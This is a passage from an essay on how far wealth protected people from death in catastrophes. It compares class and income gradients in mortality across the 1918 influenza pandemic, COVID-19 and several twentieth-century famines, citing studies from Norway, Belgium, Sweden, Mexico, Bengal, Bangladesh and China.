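Low-skilled and unskilled workers did worst, but the other classes did not rank in order of status. Among men, farmers had the smallest increase in mortality, and white-collar workers did not do significantly better than carpenters and blacksmiths. Among women, the white-collar, skilled and farming classes did not differ reliably. Low-skilled men had a larger increase than unskilled men, but so many people moved between these two classes that the distinction means little. In the pandemic year itself, white-collar men died at about 80% of the rate of low-skilled men.

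Bengtsson and colleagues argue that if food and housing were the whole explanation, death rates should have fallen steadily from the lowest class to the highest. They suspect that contact with other people at work also mattered. This would fit the result for farmers, who presumably met fewer people than factory hands did. It would also explain why white-collar men had so little advantage, since they included teachers and bookkeepers, few of whom could work from home as many did in 2020.

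These results leave out people in their twenties, who were among the hardest hit. They also don't show how the very rich fared, because a shop owner and an industrialist would both count as white-collar. Still, the study covers about 1.45 million people, so it is much stronger evidence than Kristiania's 250 deaths that being middle class gave only modest protection.

### Missing the mild wave

Avoiding infection in 1918 was not always an advantage. In the Norwegian port of Bergen, trained nurses interviewed every household in eight randomly chosen districts and asked who had been ill in each wave. Of the 10,633 people surveyed, 45% reported an influenza-like illness. Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, reanalysed the results by apartment size.

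| Apartment size | Ill, July–September 1918 | Ill, October–December 1918 | Ill, January–March 1919 | Ill in any wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 room | 27% | 15% | 11% | 45% |
| 2 rooms | 31% | 18% | 7% | 48% |
| 3 rooms | 20% | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| 4 or more rooms | 20% | 20% | 10% | 43% |

The figures for the second and third waves leave out most people who had already been ill, because few of them fell ill again. In the summer, people in small apartments were much more likely to fall ill. In the autumn the pattern reversed, and people in the largest apartments had the highest rate. After the summer wave, the share of people who had been ill was almost 9 percentage points lower in the two larger apartment sizes than in the two smaller ones. By the following spring the gap had shrunk to less than 4 points, so more than half of the infections that the better-off had apparently avoided were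 only postponed.

Mamelund suggests that richer families were more likely to be away on holiday when the summer wave reached Kristiania, while transport, hotel and industrial workers were among the first in Norway to fall ill. Consistent with this, children from the city's rich west side missed more school through influenza in the autumn than children from the poor east side. In October the city's health authorities urged people to avoid infection, especially those who had missed the mild summer wave and so lacked immunity.

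The autumn wave was much deadlier than the summer one. In Sweden, influenza killed 52 people in July 1918, the first full month of the epidemic, and thousands in the autumn. Suppose a summer infection kills 1 in 1,000 patients and makes the rest immune, while an autumn infection kills 1 in 50. Someone who catches the summer virus has a 0.1% risk of death. Someone who escapes it and then has a one in five chance of infection in the autumn has a 0.4% risk. Avoiding exposure to a disease helps people only if they can keep avoiding it until the danger has passed, or if the later infection is no worse than the one they missed.

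The crossover in Bergen is less certain than the table suggests. The summer difference has strong statistical support, but the autumn one is significant only at the 10% level. The survey recorded just 72 deaths, too few to show whether the rich were also more likely to die in the autumn. In Kristiania, where the records cover both waves, the rich parish still had fewer deaths overall. Having less immunity from the summer wave therefore seems to have reduced the advantage of the rich without reversing it.

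The pattern wasn't universal either. A survey of nine American cities in the autumn of 1918 found that poorer people were more likely to fall ill. Mamelund suggests that some American cities had no summer wave, or that the poor had gained too little immunity from it. Black Americans may have been an exception to the American pattern. In 1918, for the only time in the twentieth century, their influenza mortality was lower than that of white Americans. They often lived in crowded conditions and may have caught the milder virus earlier in the year, but *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* treats this hypothesis as unproven. *Racial disparities in mortality during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Eiermann, Wrigley-Field and colleagues, 2022) found that the racial gap in mortality narrowed by a surprisingly similar amount across cities.

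### How large the gradient was

Mamelund and colleagues searched six databases for studies of class and pandemic influenza and found nine on 1918. In six of them, poorer groups did worse on at least some measures, and in three there was no association. Across the seven estimates for 1918 that the researchers could combine, the odds of a bad outcome were 1.42 times as high in the lowest class as in the highest (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.83). The ratio for the swine flu pandemic of 2009 was almost the same, at 1.44.

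For a rare outcome such as death, an odds ratio of 1.42 means that the highest class had about 70% of the lowest class's risk. But this average combines illness with death, and data on individuals with data on districts. None of the six studies that found a gradient in 1918 could adjust for earlier illness, so tuberculosis may account for some of the effect. Wealth would still predict survival in that case, but partly because money can buy better health before an epidemic.

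One of the three studies without a gradient comes close to a natural experiment. *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918* (Summers, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) examined an outbreak that killed 77 of the about 1,200 people aboard. It found that crowding and poor ventilation raised the risk of death, while a man's occupational class before enlisting made no significant difference. As with the monks who shared a roof and a diet, people from different backgrounds had similar risks once they lived in the same conditions, although 77 deaths are too few to rule out a gap as large as the one found in Kristiania.

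Differences between neighbourhoods could be larger. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* reviews a study by Grantz and colleagues of nearly 8,000 influenza and pneumonia deaths in Chicago over seven weeks in the autumn of 1918. Death rates were 34% lower for every ten-point increase in the share of residents who owned their homes, and 32% higher for every ten-point increase in illiteracy. Surprisingly, they were 20% lower for every ten-point increase in unemployment. This may be because the measure of unemployment included people who chose not to work, many of whom were probably well off. People without jobs may also have met fewer people.

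These are differences between neighbourhoods, so they can't show whether a homeowner was safer than a tenant next door. *Lessons (Not) Learned*, a later study of Chicago, reports that death rates were highest near industrial areas, in white, immigrant and Black neighbourhoods alike. A rich neighbourhood may protect its residents partly because the people around them are healthier and live in less crowded conditions.

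### Countries and closed ports

The gaps between countries were much larger than those within cities. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), a study led by Christopher Murray of Harvard, compared excess mortality in places with good death records. The sample had 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces (CIDRAP News, *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, 2006). Excess mortality ranged from 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a 31-fold difference.

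Income per head explained about half of the variation in mortality. A place with 10% more income had 9 to 10% lower mortality, so doubling income would roughly halve deaths. The researchers attributed most of this to nutrition, existing illness, the conditions of poor communities and basic nursing. National income is a kind of wealth, but it affected survival largely through conditions that a whole society shares.

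A rough calculation shows how much location mattered. If a rich resident of the Central Provinces had a hazard ratio of 0.7 compared with the local population, about the advantage of the better-off classes in Kristiania, they would still have had a 5.5% risk of death, 22 times the average in Wisconsin. The gap between rich and poor may have been much wider in India than in Norway, but the rich resident would have needed a hazard ratio of about 0.03 to be as safe as the average person in Wisconsin.

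This comparison somewhat favours location, because it sets the most extreme places against broad social classes. A study of the very richest families might find a larger advantage than studies of white-collar workers do. Even so, the usual class gap of 1.4 to 1 is far smaller than the 31-fold difference between places.

Government decisions produced an even sharper contrast. The governor of American Samoa kept influenza out by imposing a strict quarantine on ships, as *Back to the Future* describes. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost between 19 and 22% of its people, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*. Even with a hazard ratio of 0.7, a wealthy Western Samoan would have had about a 14% risk of dying. A poor American Samoan faced no comparable danger that year, because the quarantine protected everyone on the islands.

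Most governments that tried to keep the virus out failed, either because it had already arrived or because infected people without symptoms got through. Australia kept it out until December 1918, by which time the country had avoided the worst of the pandemic. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* describes how, from October, officials held ships that had influenza on board and took the temperature of everyone in quarantine at least once a day. They also held ships from New Zealand and South Africa for seven days even if nobody was ill. Long voyages helped, since an outbreak had often ended before the ship reached port.

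Delay helped Australians because they missed the deadliest months of the pandemic. It may have harmed Bergen's better-off families, who missed the mild wave and faced the severe one without immunity. Several Pacific islands also had infections after they lifted their quarantines, but the delay seems to have reduced the damage.

A rich person could have benefited from these quarantines only by guessing which government would close its ports in time and being there before it did. By 2009 such refuges were harder to find, because commercial airlines reached every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, making timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them.

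## Working from home and access to treatment: COVID-19

In 1918 rich people could buy space and good food, but no effective treatment. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, many well-paid people could work from home, and hospitals could offer oxygen and intensive care. Vaccines followed in December 2020. The theory of fundamental causes therefore predicts a steeper social gradient in death rates than in 1918. The evidence is also much better than for 1918, because several countries can link each death to the person's tax and medical records.

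### How large the gap was

By the end of May 2020, Belgium had the highest recorded death toll per head of any country. In *The Income Gradient in Mortality during the Covid-19 Crisis*, Decoster, Minten and Spinnewijn (2021) compared deaths there from March to May 2020 with deaths in the same months of 2015 to 2019. They ranked people against others of the same age and sex by household income three years earlier. Among men aged 65 and over who lived outside nursing homes, there were 326 excess deaths per 100,000 in the bottom tenth of incomes and 131 in the top tenth. For women the figures were 269 and 96.

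But poorer Belgians die at higher rates in normal times too. In an ordinary spring, older men in the bottom tenth by income died at 1.8 times the rate of those in the top tenth, and in 2020 the ratio was 1.9. For older women, it rose from 2.1 to 2.3. Neither change was statistically significant. The figures imply that deaths rose by roughly a quarter among the poorest older men and by a little under a fifth among the richest. Decoster and colleagues found no significant excess mortality among people under 65 at any income. Men aged 40 to 64 in the bottom tenth died at about five times the rate of those in the top tenth, as in previous years.

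Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures. Drefahl, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *A population-based cohort study of socio-demographic risk factors for COVID-19 deaths*, followed 7.8 million adults there from 13 March to 7 May 2020, and 3,126 of them died of COVID-19. The researchers estimated the effects of income and education, each with the other held constant. Men in the lowest third of incomes died at 1.76 times the rate of men in the highest third, and women at 1.26 times. Men with only primary schooling died at 1.24 times the rate of men who had studied beyond secondary school, and women at 1.51 times.

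The gaps were much wider among people aged 20 to 65. The hazard ratio was 5.40 for the lowest third of incomes and 2.62 for primary schooling. These estimates are imprecise because fewer than 300 of the dead were under 70. The 95% confidence interval for the income ratio runs from 3.51 to 8.35.

Two later studies cover far more of the pandemic. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 morbidity and mortality in Sweden* (Honkaniemi and Juárez, 2026) followed 6 million residents aged 35 and over until the end of 2022. COVID-19 killed 18,126 of them. Among people aged 55 and over, the top third by income had half the odds of death of the bottom third. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality* (Löve, Priebe and colleagues, 2026) followed adults through four waves to March 2022. Among those aged 18 to 69, COVID-19 killed 4.2 in every 10,000 people with incomes below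 the poverty threshold and 1.9 in every 10,000 above it.

In the Netherlands, people over 50 in the poorest fifth were about three times as likely to die of COVID-19 in 2021 as those in the richest fifth, according to Milkovska, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of prior health and vaccination to inequality in COVID-19 mortality*.

In Mexico the gap was wider. An earlier study led by Arceo Gómez used records of formally employed workers whom the Mexican Social Security Institute had tested for the virus. *¿Del #Quédateencasa a la (in)movilidad (social)?* (Arceo Gómez, 2025) restates its finding that workers in the lowest tenth of earnings were five times as likely to die as those in the highest tenth. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for existing illnesses and social characteristics.

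By contrast, Arceo Gómez analysed answers from 5,931 people in a newer Mexican household survey and found no systematic difference in wealth between households that had lost someone to COVID-19 and those that had not. But only 209 households reported a death, and the comparison did not adjust for age. It also measured household assets rather than workers' earnings. The finding is a reason not to apply the fivefold figure to all Mexicans, but it isn't strong evidence against the figure for formal workers.

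| Study | Group and period | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoster and colleagues | Belgian men 65+, spring 2020 | Excess deaths, bottom and top tenths | 2.5 |
| Decoster and colleagues | The same men | All deaths, bottom and top tenths | 1.9 |
| Drefahl and colleagues | Swedes aged 20–65, spring 2020 | COVID-19 deaths, bottom and top thirds | 5.4 |
| Honkaniemi and Juárez | Swedes 55+, 2020–22 | COVID-19 deaths, bottom and top thirds | 2.0 |
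| Löve and colleagues | Swedes aged 18–69, 2020–22 | COVID-19 deaths, below and above poverty threshold | 2.2 |
| Milkovska and colleagues | Dutch people over 50, 2021 | COVID-19 deaths, bottom and top fifths | about 3 |
| Arceo Gómez | Mexican formal workers | COVID-19 deaths, bottom and top tenths | about 5 |

Age explains much of the variation. Income made a large difference to death rates among working-age Swedes and a much smaller one among pensioners. Since most victims were old, an average over all adults mainly reflects the smaller gap. The Mexican study covered only workers, so it would probably have found a wider gap than the Belgian one even if the two countries had been identical. Studies that compare the top and bottom tenths also tend to find larger gaps than those that compare thirds.

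The ratio also depends on which deaths are counted. For the same Belgian men over the same three months, it was 2.5 for excess deaths and 1.9 for all deaths.

A fivefold gap is less remarkable given that the ordinary gap among working-age Belgian men was also about five to one. In Sweden, most of the social differences in COVID-19 deaths resembled those in deaths from other causes. Lewis, Dack and colleagues (2021), in *Was the risk of death among the population of teachers*, found that deaths from COVID-19 correlated strongly with deaths from everything else across occupations in England and Wales. So in these countries, wealth seems to have protected people from COVID-19 about as well as it protects them from other causes of death.

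Elsewhere the pandemic widened the usual gap in mortality more clearly. *Assessing educational disparities in COVID-19 related excess mortality in Spain* describes studies from the United States and South Korea in which people with little education had the largest rise in overall mortality in 2020. Deaths from some causes other than COVID-19, such as cancer and heart disease, rose among people with little education and fell among the highly educated.

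### Who could stay at home

People who worked from home met fewer infected people. *Did in-person work contribute to racial disparities in COVID-19 mortality?* points out that they could also keep working through a mild illness without infecting their colleagues. Essential workers had to work in person.

In Mexico City, infection rates in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods were five times those in the wealthiest fifth, according to an analysis published by LSE (2021). A third of the wealthiest neighbourhoods recorded no cases between July and November 2020. These figures depend on who took a test. In the Mexican household survey, people who had grown up in the richest fifth of households reported the most infections, and Arceo Gómez suspects this is because they had better access to tests. If testing was also more common in the capital's rich neighbourhoods, the true gap there was wider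 than the recorded one.

Deaths by occupation show the same divide between office workers and people who had to work in person. *COVID-19 mortality across occupations and secondary risks for elderly individuals* found that Swedish taxi and bus drivers of working age had more than four times the COVID-19 death risk of skilled workers in IT, economics and administration. *Occupational differences in COVID-19 hospital admission and mortality risks* studied people in Scotland aged 40 to 64 before vaccines were widely available. Among men, death rates were highest in transport jobs, notably taxi driving, and among kitchen assistants and waiters. Among women, they were highest in factory jobs such as assembling, sorting, packing and canning.

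It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the work itself. When the Swedish researchers adjusted for education, income and country of birth, the drivers' relative risk fell from more than 4 to 1.41, so most of the original gap reflected who drives taxis and buses. But the adjustment may remove too much, since low pay and exposure at work usually go together. Contact with the public also didn't always mean a high risk. Swedish police officers and guards had a lower death risk than the skilled office workers.

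The danger of particular jobs also changed during the pandemic. *Longitudinal changes in proportionate mortality due to COVID-19 by occupation* compared English and Welsh workers over three periods up to October 2021. Healthcare professionals had higher odds of dying from COVID-19 than non-essential workers only in the first period, which ended in September 2020. This may be because they later had better protective equipment and early access to vaccines. For social care workers, food retail workers and bus drivers, the odds stayed high until May 2021. Only taxi drivers had higher odds in all three periods.

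High rank was not always an advantage after infection. *Can pre-existing medical conditions explain occupational differences in COVID-19 disease severity?* reports that, among infected people in a sample of 3.17 million insured Germans, managers died at a higher rate than employees with no leadership role. These rates are unadjusted, though, and managers are probably older on average.

Location could matter more than income. Men in Stockholm county died of COVID-19 at 4.5 times the rate of men elsewhere in Sweden, after adjustment for income and education, but at only 1.2 times the rate from other causes. In Belgium, Decoster and colleagues found that location accounted for about half of the increase in the link between household income and mortality. The number of infections in each municipality fully explained why average local income had become a stronger predictor of death.

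Travel seems to have exposed some affluent people and places to the virus first, before residents had reason to stay at home. Returning ski tourists probably brought it to Belgium after the February holidays. Decoster and colleagues also cite a study of American counties in which richer counties had more deaths in the first months and fewer later.

Income gave no measurable protection in Belgian nursing homes. About 3.6% of all residents died of COVID-19 between March and May 2020, and mortality rose by about the same amount in every income group. Mortality in the homes had not clearly varied with income before the pandemic either. As on the New Zealand troop ship in 1918, people who shared living quarters had similar risks whatever their background.

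### Health before infection and treatment after it

Milkovska and colleagues come closest to measuring how much each step contributed to the gap in deaths. They used prescriptions, hospital records, age, sex and income to predict how long each of 6.6 million Dutch people over 50 would have lived without the pandemic. They then estimated how much the gap between the poorest and richest fifths would shrink if the poorest had the same predicted health, or the same vaccination rate, as the richest.

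| Part of the gap in COVID-19 deaths, 2021 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Health before the pandemic | 67% | 46% |
| Vaccination | 14% | 19% |
| Everything else | 19% | 35% |

The remainder includes exposure and medical care. The researchers suspect it was mostly exposure, because Dutch health insurance is compulsory and patients pay little themselves. The shares might have been different in spring 2020, when there was no vaccine and being able to stay at home probably mattered more.

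*Inequitable impact of infection* (Gustafsson, San Sebastian and colleagues, 2021) followed 74,659 people in Sweden with confirmed infections in the first wave, about 8% of whom died. After adjustment for age, sex, education and country of birth, people at the bottom of the income scale died at an estimated 1.94 times the rate of people at the top. Adjusting for chronic illness as well only reduced this to 1.90, so earlier illness explained almost none of the gap.

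The two studies measured health differently. The Swedish researchers used a standard score for chronic diseases diagnosed in hospitals and specialist clinics, which misses much of the variation in health. The Dutch team made its predictions separately for each income group, so they also reflect differences in smoking, obesity and working conditions. The Dutch figure of 67% therefore probably includes some effects that aren't due to health, while the Swedish result probably understates the role of health. The Swedish sample is also unusual because almost a quarter of the patients went to hospital, which suggests that many people with mild infections never took a test.

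Richer people could benefit from better hospital care only where its quality varied. *Coronavirus Disease-2019 Survival in Mexico* links public-sector treatment to higher mortality, through mechanical ventilation and access to intensive care. Mexico News Daily reports that 92% of Mexico's COVID-19 deaths in the first year happened in public facilities and 2% in private hospitals. Without the number of patients in each kind of hospital, these percentages are weak evidence about who received better care.

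A lack of insurance can't explain the fivefold gap among Mexican workers, since all of them had formal jobs and were tested at the same public institution. Some may still have had better access to good hospitals than others. Some of the best-paid workers probably used private clinics and so are missing from the data, which could bias the result in either direction.

### Free vaccines and unequal uptake

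Among Dutch people with the same income and predicted health, those who were fully vaccinated were 79 to 86% less likely to die of COVID-19. If COVID-19 followed the pattern of polio, vaccines would first widen the gap between rich and poor and then close it.

In England, the gap in death rates between the most and least deprived areas did shrink. *Ecological study of the association between the English national vaccination programme* (Bennett, Bambra and colleagues, 2025) compared death rates in 307 local authorities from March 2020 to December 2022. The ratio of the weekly death rate in the most deprived fifth of areas to that in the least deprived fifth was about 6.9 at its highest and about 1.2 by the end of the study. The ratio did not fall steadily, and one of its two peaks came in the summer of 2021, half a year into the vaccination programme.

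The state offered vaccines to every adult, but people in poorer areas were less likely to take them, and the difference grew with each dose. By the end of 2022, 82% of people in the least deprived areas had had a first dose, compared with 74% in the most deprived. For the third dose, the figures were 67% and 52%. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the gap in deaths grew by a further 119 per 100,000 after vaccination began, and that it would have grown by 40 if uptake had been equal. The confidence interval for the 40 runs from 4 to 77, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

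These results describe areas, not individuals, and vaccination may not explain all of the narrowing. Poor areas had probably had more infections by 2022, which left survivors with some immunity, as the mild wave of 1918 did for poorer families in Bergen. The gap narrowed less in the Netherlands. *Quantifying the Health Burden of COVID-19 Using Individual Estimates* counted 2.7 times as many COVID-19 deaths in the lowest income group as in the highest over 2020 and 2021, and the poor had higher mortality both before and after vaccines became available.

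The survival advantage of richer countries followed a similar course. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found higher excess mortality in emerging economies than in advanced ones in 2020 and 2021. The difference was largest in 2021, when rich countries were generally ahead in vaccination. From 2022 there was no consistent difference.

### The very rich and the people who kept working

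These studies provide little evidence about how the richest 1% fared. The study of Mexican workers ranked them by income percentile, but its main result compares the top and bottom tenths. The Belgian study also used tenths, and most of the others used broader groups. A study of Californian deaths from 2019 to 2024, described in CIDRAP's *Life expectancy didn't return to baseline after COVID pandemic, data suggest*, compared neighbourhoods in four income bands. Belgian tax records also leave out most income from capital, so someone who lived on dividends could be ranked well below their true position.

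A billionaire with a remote house and private doctors could presumably have avoided the virus until there was a vaccine, but people who were merely well-off already had a low risk of dying from it. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic killed about 0.13% of older Belgian men in the top tenth of incomes, so even perfect protection could have lowered their risk of death by only about 0.13 percentage points. Age made a much larger difference than income. In Sweden, people aged 85 and over had 54 times the odds of death of those aged 55 to 64, while people in the lowest third of incomes had twice the odds of those in the highest third.

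COVID-19 was also mild enough for the rest of the economy to keep running. The official worldwide death toll was just over 7 million, less than 0.1% of humanity. The true toll was higher (in Mexico, excess deaths were more than double the confirmed ones), but still far below the tenth of humanity that defines a non-extinction catastrophe. Even among Swedes under 70 with incomes below the poverty threshold, COVID-19 killed only about 1 in 2,400 over two years. Taxi drivers, packers and nurses had a much higher risk than people working from home, but too few of them died to leave transport, food supplies or hospitals without staff.

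Staying at home was a temporary defence, and it worked best for people who could keep it up until they were vaccinated. Most had to wait about a year. During that time they needed food deliveries, electricity, an internet connection and an employer who could still pay them. The vaccines came from laboratories and factories that had stayed open, and health workers had to give the injections in person. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in 2021.

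## Access to food: famine deaths by class

Families who stayed at home in 2020 relied on other people to keep growing, shipping and delivering their food. In a famine, part of the population loses that supply, and death rates can differ much more between rich and poor than in an epidemic. A family that outbids others for scarce rice also leaves less for everyone else, whereas a London merchant who fled the plague took nothing from the neighbours who stayed.

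### What a person can command

The standard account of how this happens is the economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981), which points out that people can starve in a place that has enough food, because starvation depends on who can get it. Sen calls the full range of goods a person can legally obtain their entitlement. In a market economy, it comes from what they own or inherit, what they produce, and what they can get by working or trading. The state may add a pension, relief or a ration. People starve when their entitlement doesn't include enough food.

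This can happen in two ways. People can lose what they have, for instance by selling their land or becoming too ill to work. Or they can keep it but have it buy less, because wages have fallen, food prices have risen or nobody is hiring. The word "entitlement" carries no moral approval. Sen stresses in *Food, Economics and Entitlements* that it describes what the law allows, and that people can starve next to a full granary without anyone breaking the law.

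Suppose every family in a village needs 40 kg of rice a month, and rice costs 1 rupee per kilogram. A labourer's family earns 60 rupees a month, a smallholder's family grows 50 kg, and a landowner's family grows 200 kg. Then the price triples. The table shows how much rice each family could eat if it spent all its wages on rice or kept its whole crop.

| Family | Normal month | Price triples, same harvest | Price triples, harvest falls 40% |
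|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer | 60 kg | 20 kg | 20 kg |
| Smallholder | 50 kg | 50 kg | 30 kg |
| Landowner | 200 kg | 200 kg | 120 kg |

If the harvest is unchanged, the village has as much food as before, but the labourer's family can buy only half of what it needs. The landowner eats as usual and sells the other 160 kg for 480 rupees instead of 160. If the harvest also fails, the smallholder is 10 kg short each month and needs 30 rupees to buy them. The landowner still has 80 kg to sell, for 240 rupees, which is more than in a normal month. The harvest would have to fall by more than 80% before the landowner's family went hungry.

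The example understates the labourer's risk because it assumes the labourer keeps the job. Sen notes that when a cyclone destroys part of a crop, farmers may dismiss some of their labourers, who then have no income. Sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop, would all get less rice, but none would be left with nothing. They may be no richer than labourers in a normal year, but they are safer when prices soar because they are paid in food. Barbers, weavers and rickshaw-pullers are as exposed as labourers. So a person's chance of surviving a famine depends on the form of their income as well as its size.

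### Was there enough rice in Bengal?

Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943–44. It killed more than two million of the province's roughly sixty million people, according to *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007). Japan had conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice exports. Fearing an invasion, British officials removed rice from coastal districts and destroyed boats that the Japanese might have used. The price of rice tripled between mid-1942 and mid-1943.

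Sen argued that Bengal had no exceptional shortage of food. In his account, war spending raised incomes in and around Calcutta, while speculation and panic buying kept rice off the market. The price of rice rose beyond what rural labourers could pay, though city dwellers could still afford it.

The economist Peter Bowbrick objects that well-paid workers' extra consumption was too small to explain the famine. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, Bowbrick calculates that if a tenth of the population had raised its daily cereal consumption from 14 to 17 ounces, total demand would have risen by only 1.8%. To cause the famine, a million well-paid workers would have had to eat about six times their normal intake. Bowbrick concludes that the harvest had failed and that, without large imports, a great many people were bound to die, though the market determined which ones.

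Ó Gráda also thinks the shortage was real. In the summer of 1943 the provincial government sent some 30,000 full-time workers to search for hidden rice. They found about 100,000 tons in large hoards, roughly 1% of a normal year's output. If merchants had been holding back much more, prices should have collapsed when the next crop arrived and they had to sell. Prices fell, but *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) finds that in early 1944 rice still cost about as much in real terms as it had two years earlier.

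Nobody knows how large the shortage was. The official inquiry put it at about three weeks' supply, but its chairman later admitted relying on "quite unreliable data". Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, describes the debate over the causes as unresolved. The evidence against large hoards seems strong, but a smaller harvest doesn't explain who died. The crop failed worst in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east. At the height of the famine, rice cost up to 80 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in parts of the east, twice the black-market price in Calcutta. Ó Gráda found that the fall in farm output explained little of the rise in deaths across 24 districts.

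If prices rise without a shortage, landowners gain because their crop is worth more. If the harvest fails, in a standard trade model rents fall along with wages, and farmers suffer too. A large landowner might therefore end the famine richer or poorer, but would have enough to eat either way. A real shortage mainly endangers people in the middle, like the smallholder in the example, who can normally feed themselves.

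### Labourers, traders and smallholders

Surveys in Bengal recorded economic ruin by occupation more fully than deaths by occupation. In 1944–45 the Indian Statistical Institute questioned almost 16,000 households in 386 villages. The table shows the share of families in each occupation that had moved to a worse one between January 1943 and May 1944.

| Occupation in January 1943 | Moved to an inferior occupation |
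|---|---|
| Trade | 23.2% |
| Farming combined with wage labour | 8.8% |
| Farming | 7.5% |
| Crafts | 5.4% |
| Farm labour | 3.5% |
| Owning land without farming it | 3.2% |
| Professions and services | 1.5% |

The low figure for farm labourers is misleading because they had few worse occupations to fall into, and the survey could not include families that had died out. The survey also found that landless people suffered most. The figures are more useful for comparing groups that started higher up. Farmers were more than twice as likely to lose their position as people who owned land without working it, and five times as likely as families in the professions and services.

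A survey of destitute migrants in Calcutta in September 1943 found that day labourers were the largest group. Just over a fifth were farmers who owned or rented land and had never worked for wages. About a third of the families in the village survey lived from farming alone, so farmers appear to have been less likely than others to become destitute, though many still did. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different areas.

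Many smallholders survived by giving up their land. Bengalis made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and 23% of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. Most sellers needed money for food. Their land went to people who still had cash or were owed debts, so the famine probably left some of the rich with more land.

The death records contain little information about class. *Death and Disease in the Bengal Famine*, part of the official inquiry's report, counts 688,846 more registered deaths in 1943 than in an average year. The death rate rose from 21.2 to 30.9 per 1,000, and nearly all the increase came in the second half of the year. These figures leave out unregistered deaths and the many people who died in 1944.

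### Death rates by landholding

Bangladesh, which includes what had been eastern Bengal, suffered another famine in 1974–75. It killed about 2% of the population (Hossain, 2025, *Theorising the politics of famine*). This time, a health project was keeping records in Companiganj, a coastal district of 120,000 people. The project surveyed a tenth of the district's residents and calculated death rates by how much land each family held (McCord, 1977, *Integration of Health, Nutrition, and Family Planning*).

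| Land held by family | Deaths per 1,000, 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 26 | 16 |
| Up to 1 acre | 27 | 19 | 13 |
| 1 to 3 acres | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| More than 3 acres | 14 | 14 | 12 |

In 1975, landless people died at 2.4 times the rate of people with more than three acres. Among children aged one to four, the ratio was about 3.5. Landless families had 92 deaths per 1,000 children in this age group, and the families with the most land had 26. By 1977 food supplies had recovered and the ratio for all ages had fallen to 1.3.

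If 1977 was a normal year, the famine caused 18 excess deaths per 1,000 among the landless in 1975 and 2 per 1,000 in the top group, a ratio of nine to one. The baseline seems reasonable because Companiganj's overall death rate in 1977 was 14.6 per 1,000, the same as in Matlab, a similar area, in 1973–74. By comparison, excess deaths among older Belgian men in the spring of 2020 were 2.5 times as high in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth.

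The nine-to-one ratio is imprecise because the sample had about 12,000 people, so the rate for the top group is probably based on a few dozen deaths at most. Some families may also have become landless because of the famine, or because illness had already stopped them working. But the overall pattern in 1975 is unlikely to be due to chance, and physicians who interviewed the bereaved families attributed the whole increase in deaths that year to starvation or to chronic diarrhoea with malnutrition.

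A larger study, *Sociodemographic differentials in mortality during the 1974–75 famine in a rural area* (Razzaque, 1989), found a similar gap. It ranked households by the goods they owned before the famine, so land sales during the famine did not affect the ranking. Mortality rose by 117% among the poor and 28% among the rich. The increase among the rich was statistically significant only for people aged 65 and over.

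The "rich" families in Companiganj were rich only compared with their neighbors. Income there averaged about $80 a year per person, and half of all families held less than half an acre of land. A family with four acres had far fewer resources than a large landlord, but it could feed itself, which was enough to prevent most of the excess deaths.

### Food by rank

Governments can also decide who eats. A ration card is an entitlement too, and it keeps its value when market prices rise, as long as the government can supply the food. In 1943 the authorities in Bengal gave priority to Calcutta, where up to a million people worked in war production. In late December 1942 they seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city to feed these "priority classes". Bowbrick notes that the special schemes never covered more than a quarter of Calcutta's population and that shortages often forced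 cuts. Even so, a factory worker in the city had a claim to food that a richer trader in an eastern village lacked.

German and Finnish forces cut Leningrad off by land in September 1941, and rations soon mattered more there than wages. At the lowest point, in November and December, manual workers received 250 grams of bread a day, while office workers, dependants and children received 125. Senior Communist Party officials had better-supplied canteens. The ration scale shows whom the authorities wanted to keep alive, but not how much the extra food reduced anyone's risk of death. Manual workers also needed more calories, which offset some of the benefit of their larger ration.

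During China's famine of 1959–61, townspeople had a stronger claim to grain than the farmers who grew it. The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise rapidly. Estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to more than 30 million. In 1959 grain production fell by 15%. The state took so much that the grain left in the countryside fell by 23%, while the amount allocated to the towns rose by 14%.

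The towns lost their advantage in 1960, when production fell by a further 16% and the urban allocation fell by 35%. Both town and country then had 25–30% less grain than in 1958. These totals don't allow for migration, but they suggest that supplies fell sharply in the towns about a year later than in the countryside. Death rates still differed greatly between places. Mortality barely changed in some areas, including Shanghai, while in the rural province of Anhui 69 in every 1,000 people died in 1960.

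To see whether politics explained such differences, Ó Gráda compared death rates in 1959–60 with those in 1957–58 across 23 provinces. After adjusting for income, crop losses and the use of communal canteens, he found that the ratio of famine to pre-famine death rates was about 17% lower for each extra percentage point of the population in the Communist Party. Membership ranged from 0.7% to 3.1%, so a province at the top of that range would be expected to have a ratio about a third lower than one at the bottom.

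This doesn't show that party members survived more often than their neighbours. They were at most about 3% of a province's population, so even if none of them had died, the provincial death rate would have been only slightly lower. Ó Gráda suggests that provinces where support for the leadership was strongest may have been most able to get food from the state. If so, political connections protected whole provinces, including residents who had no connections themselves. With only 23 provinces, some other difference between them could also explain the result.

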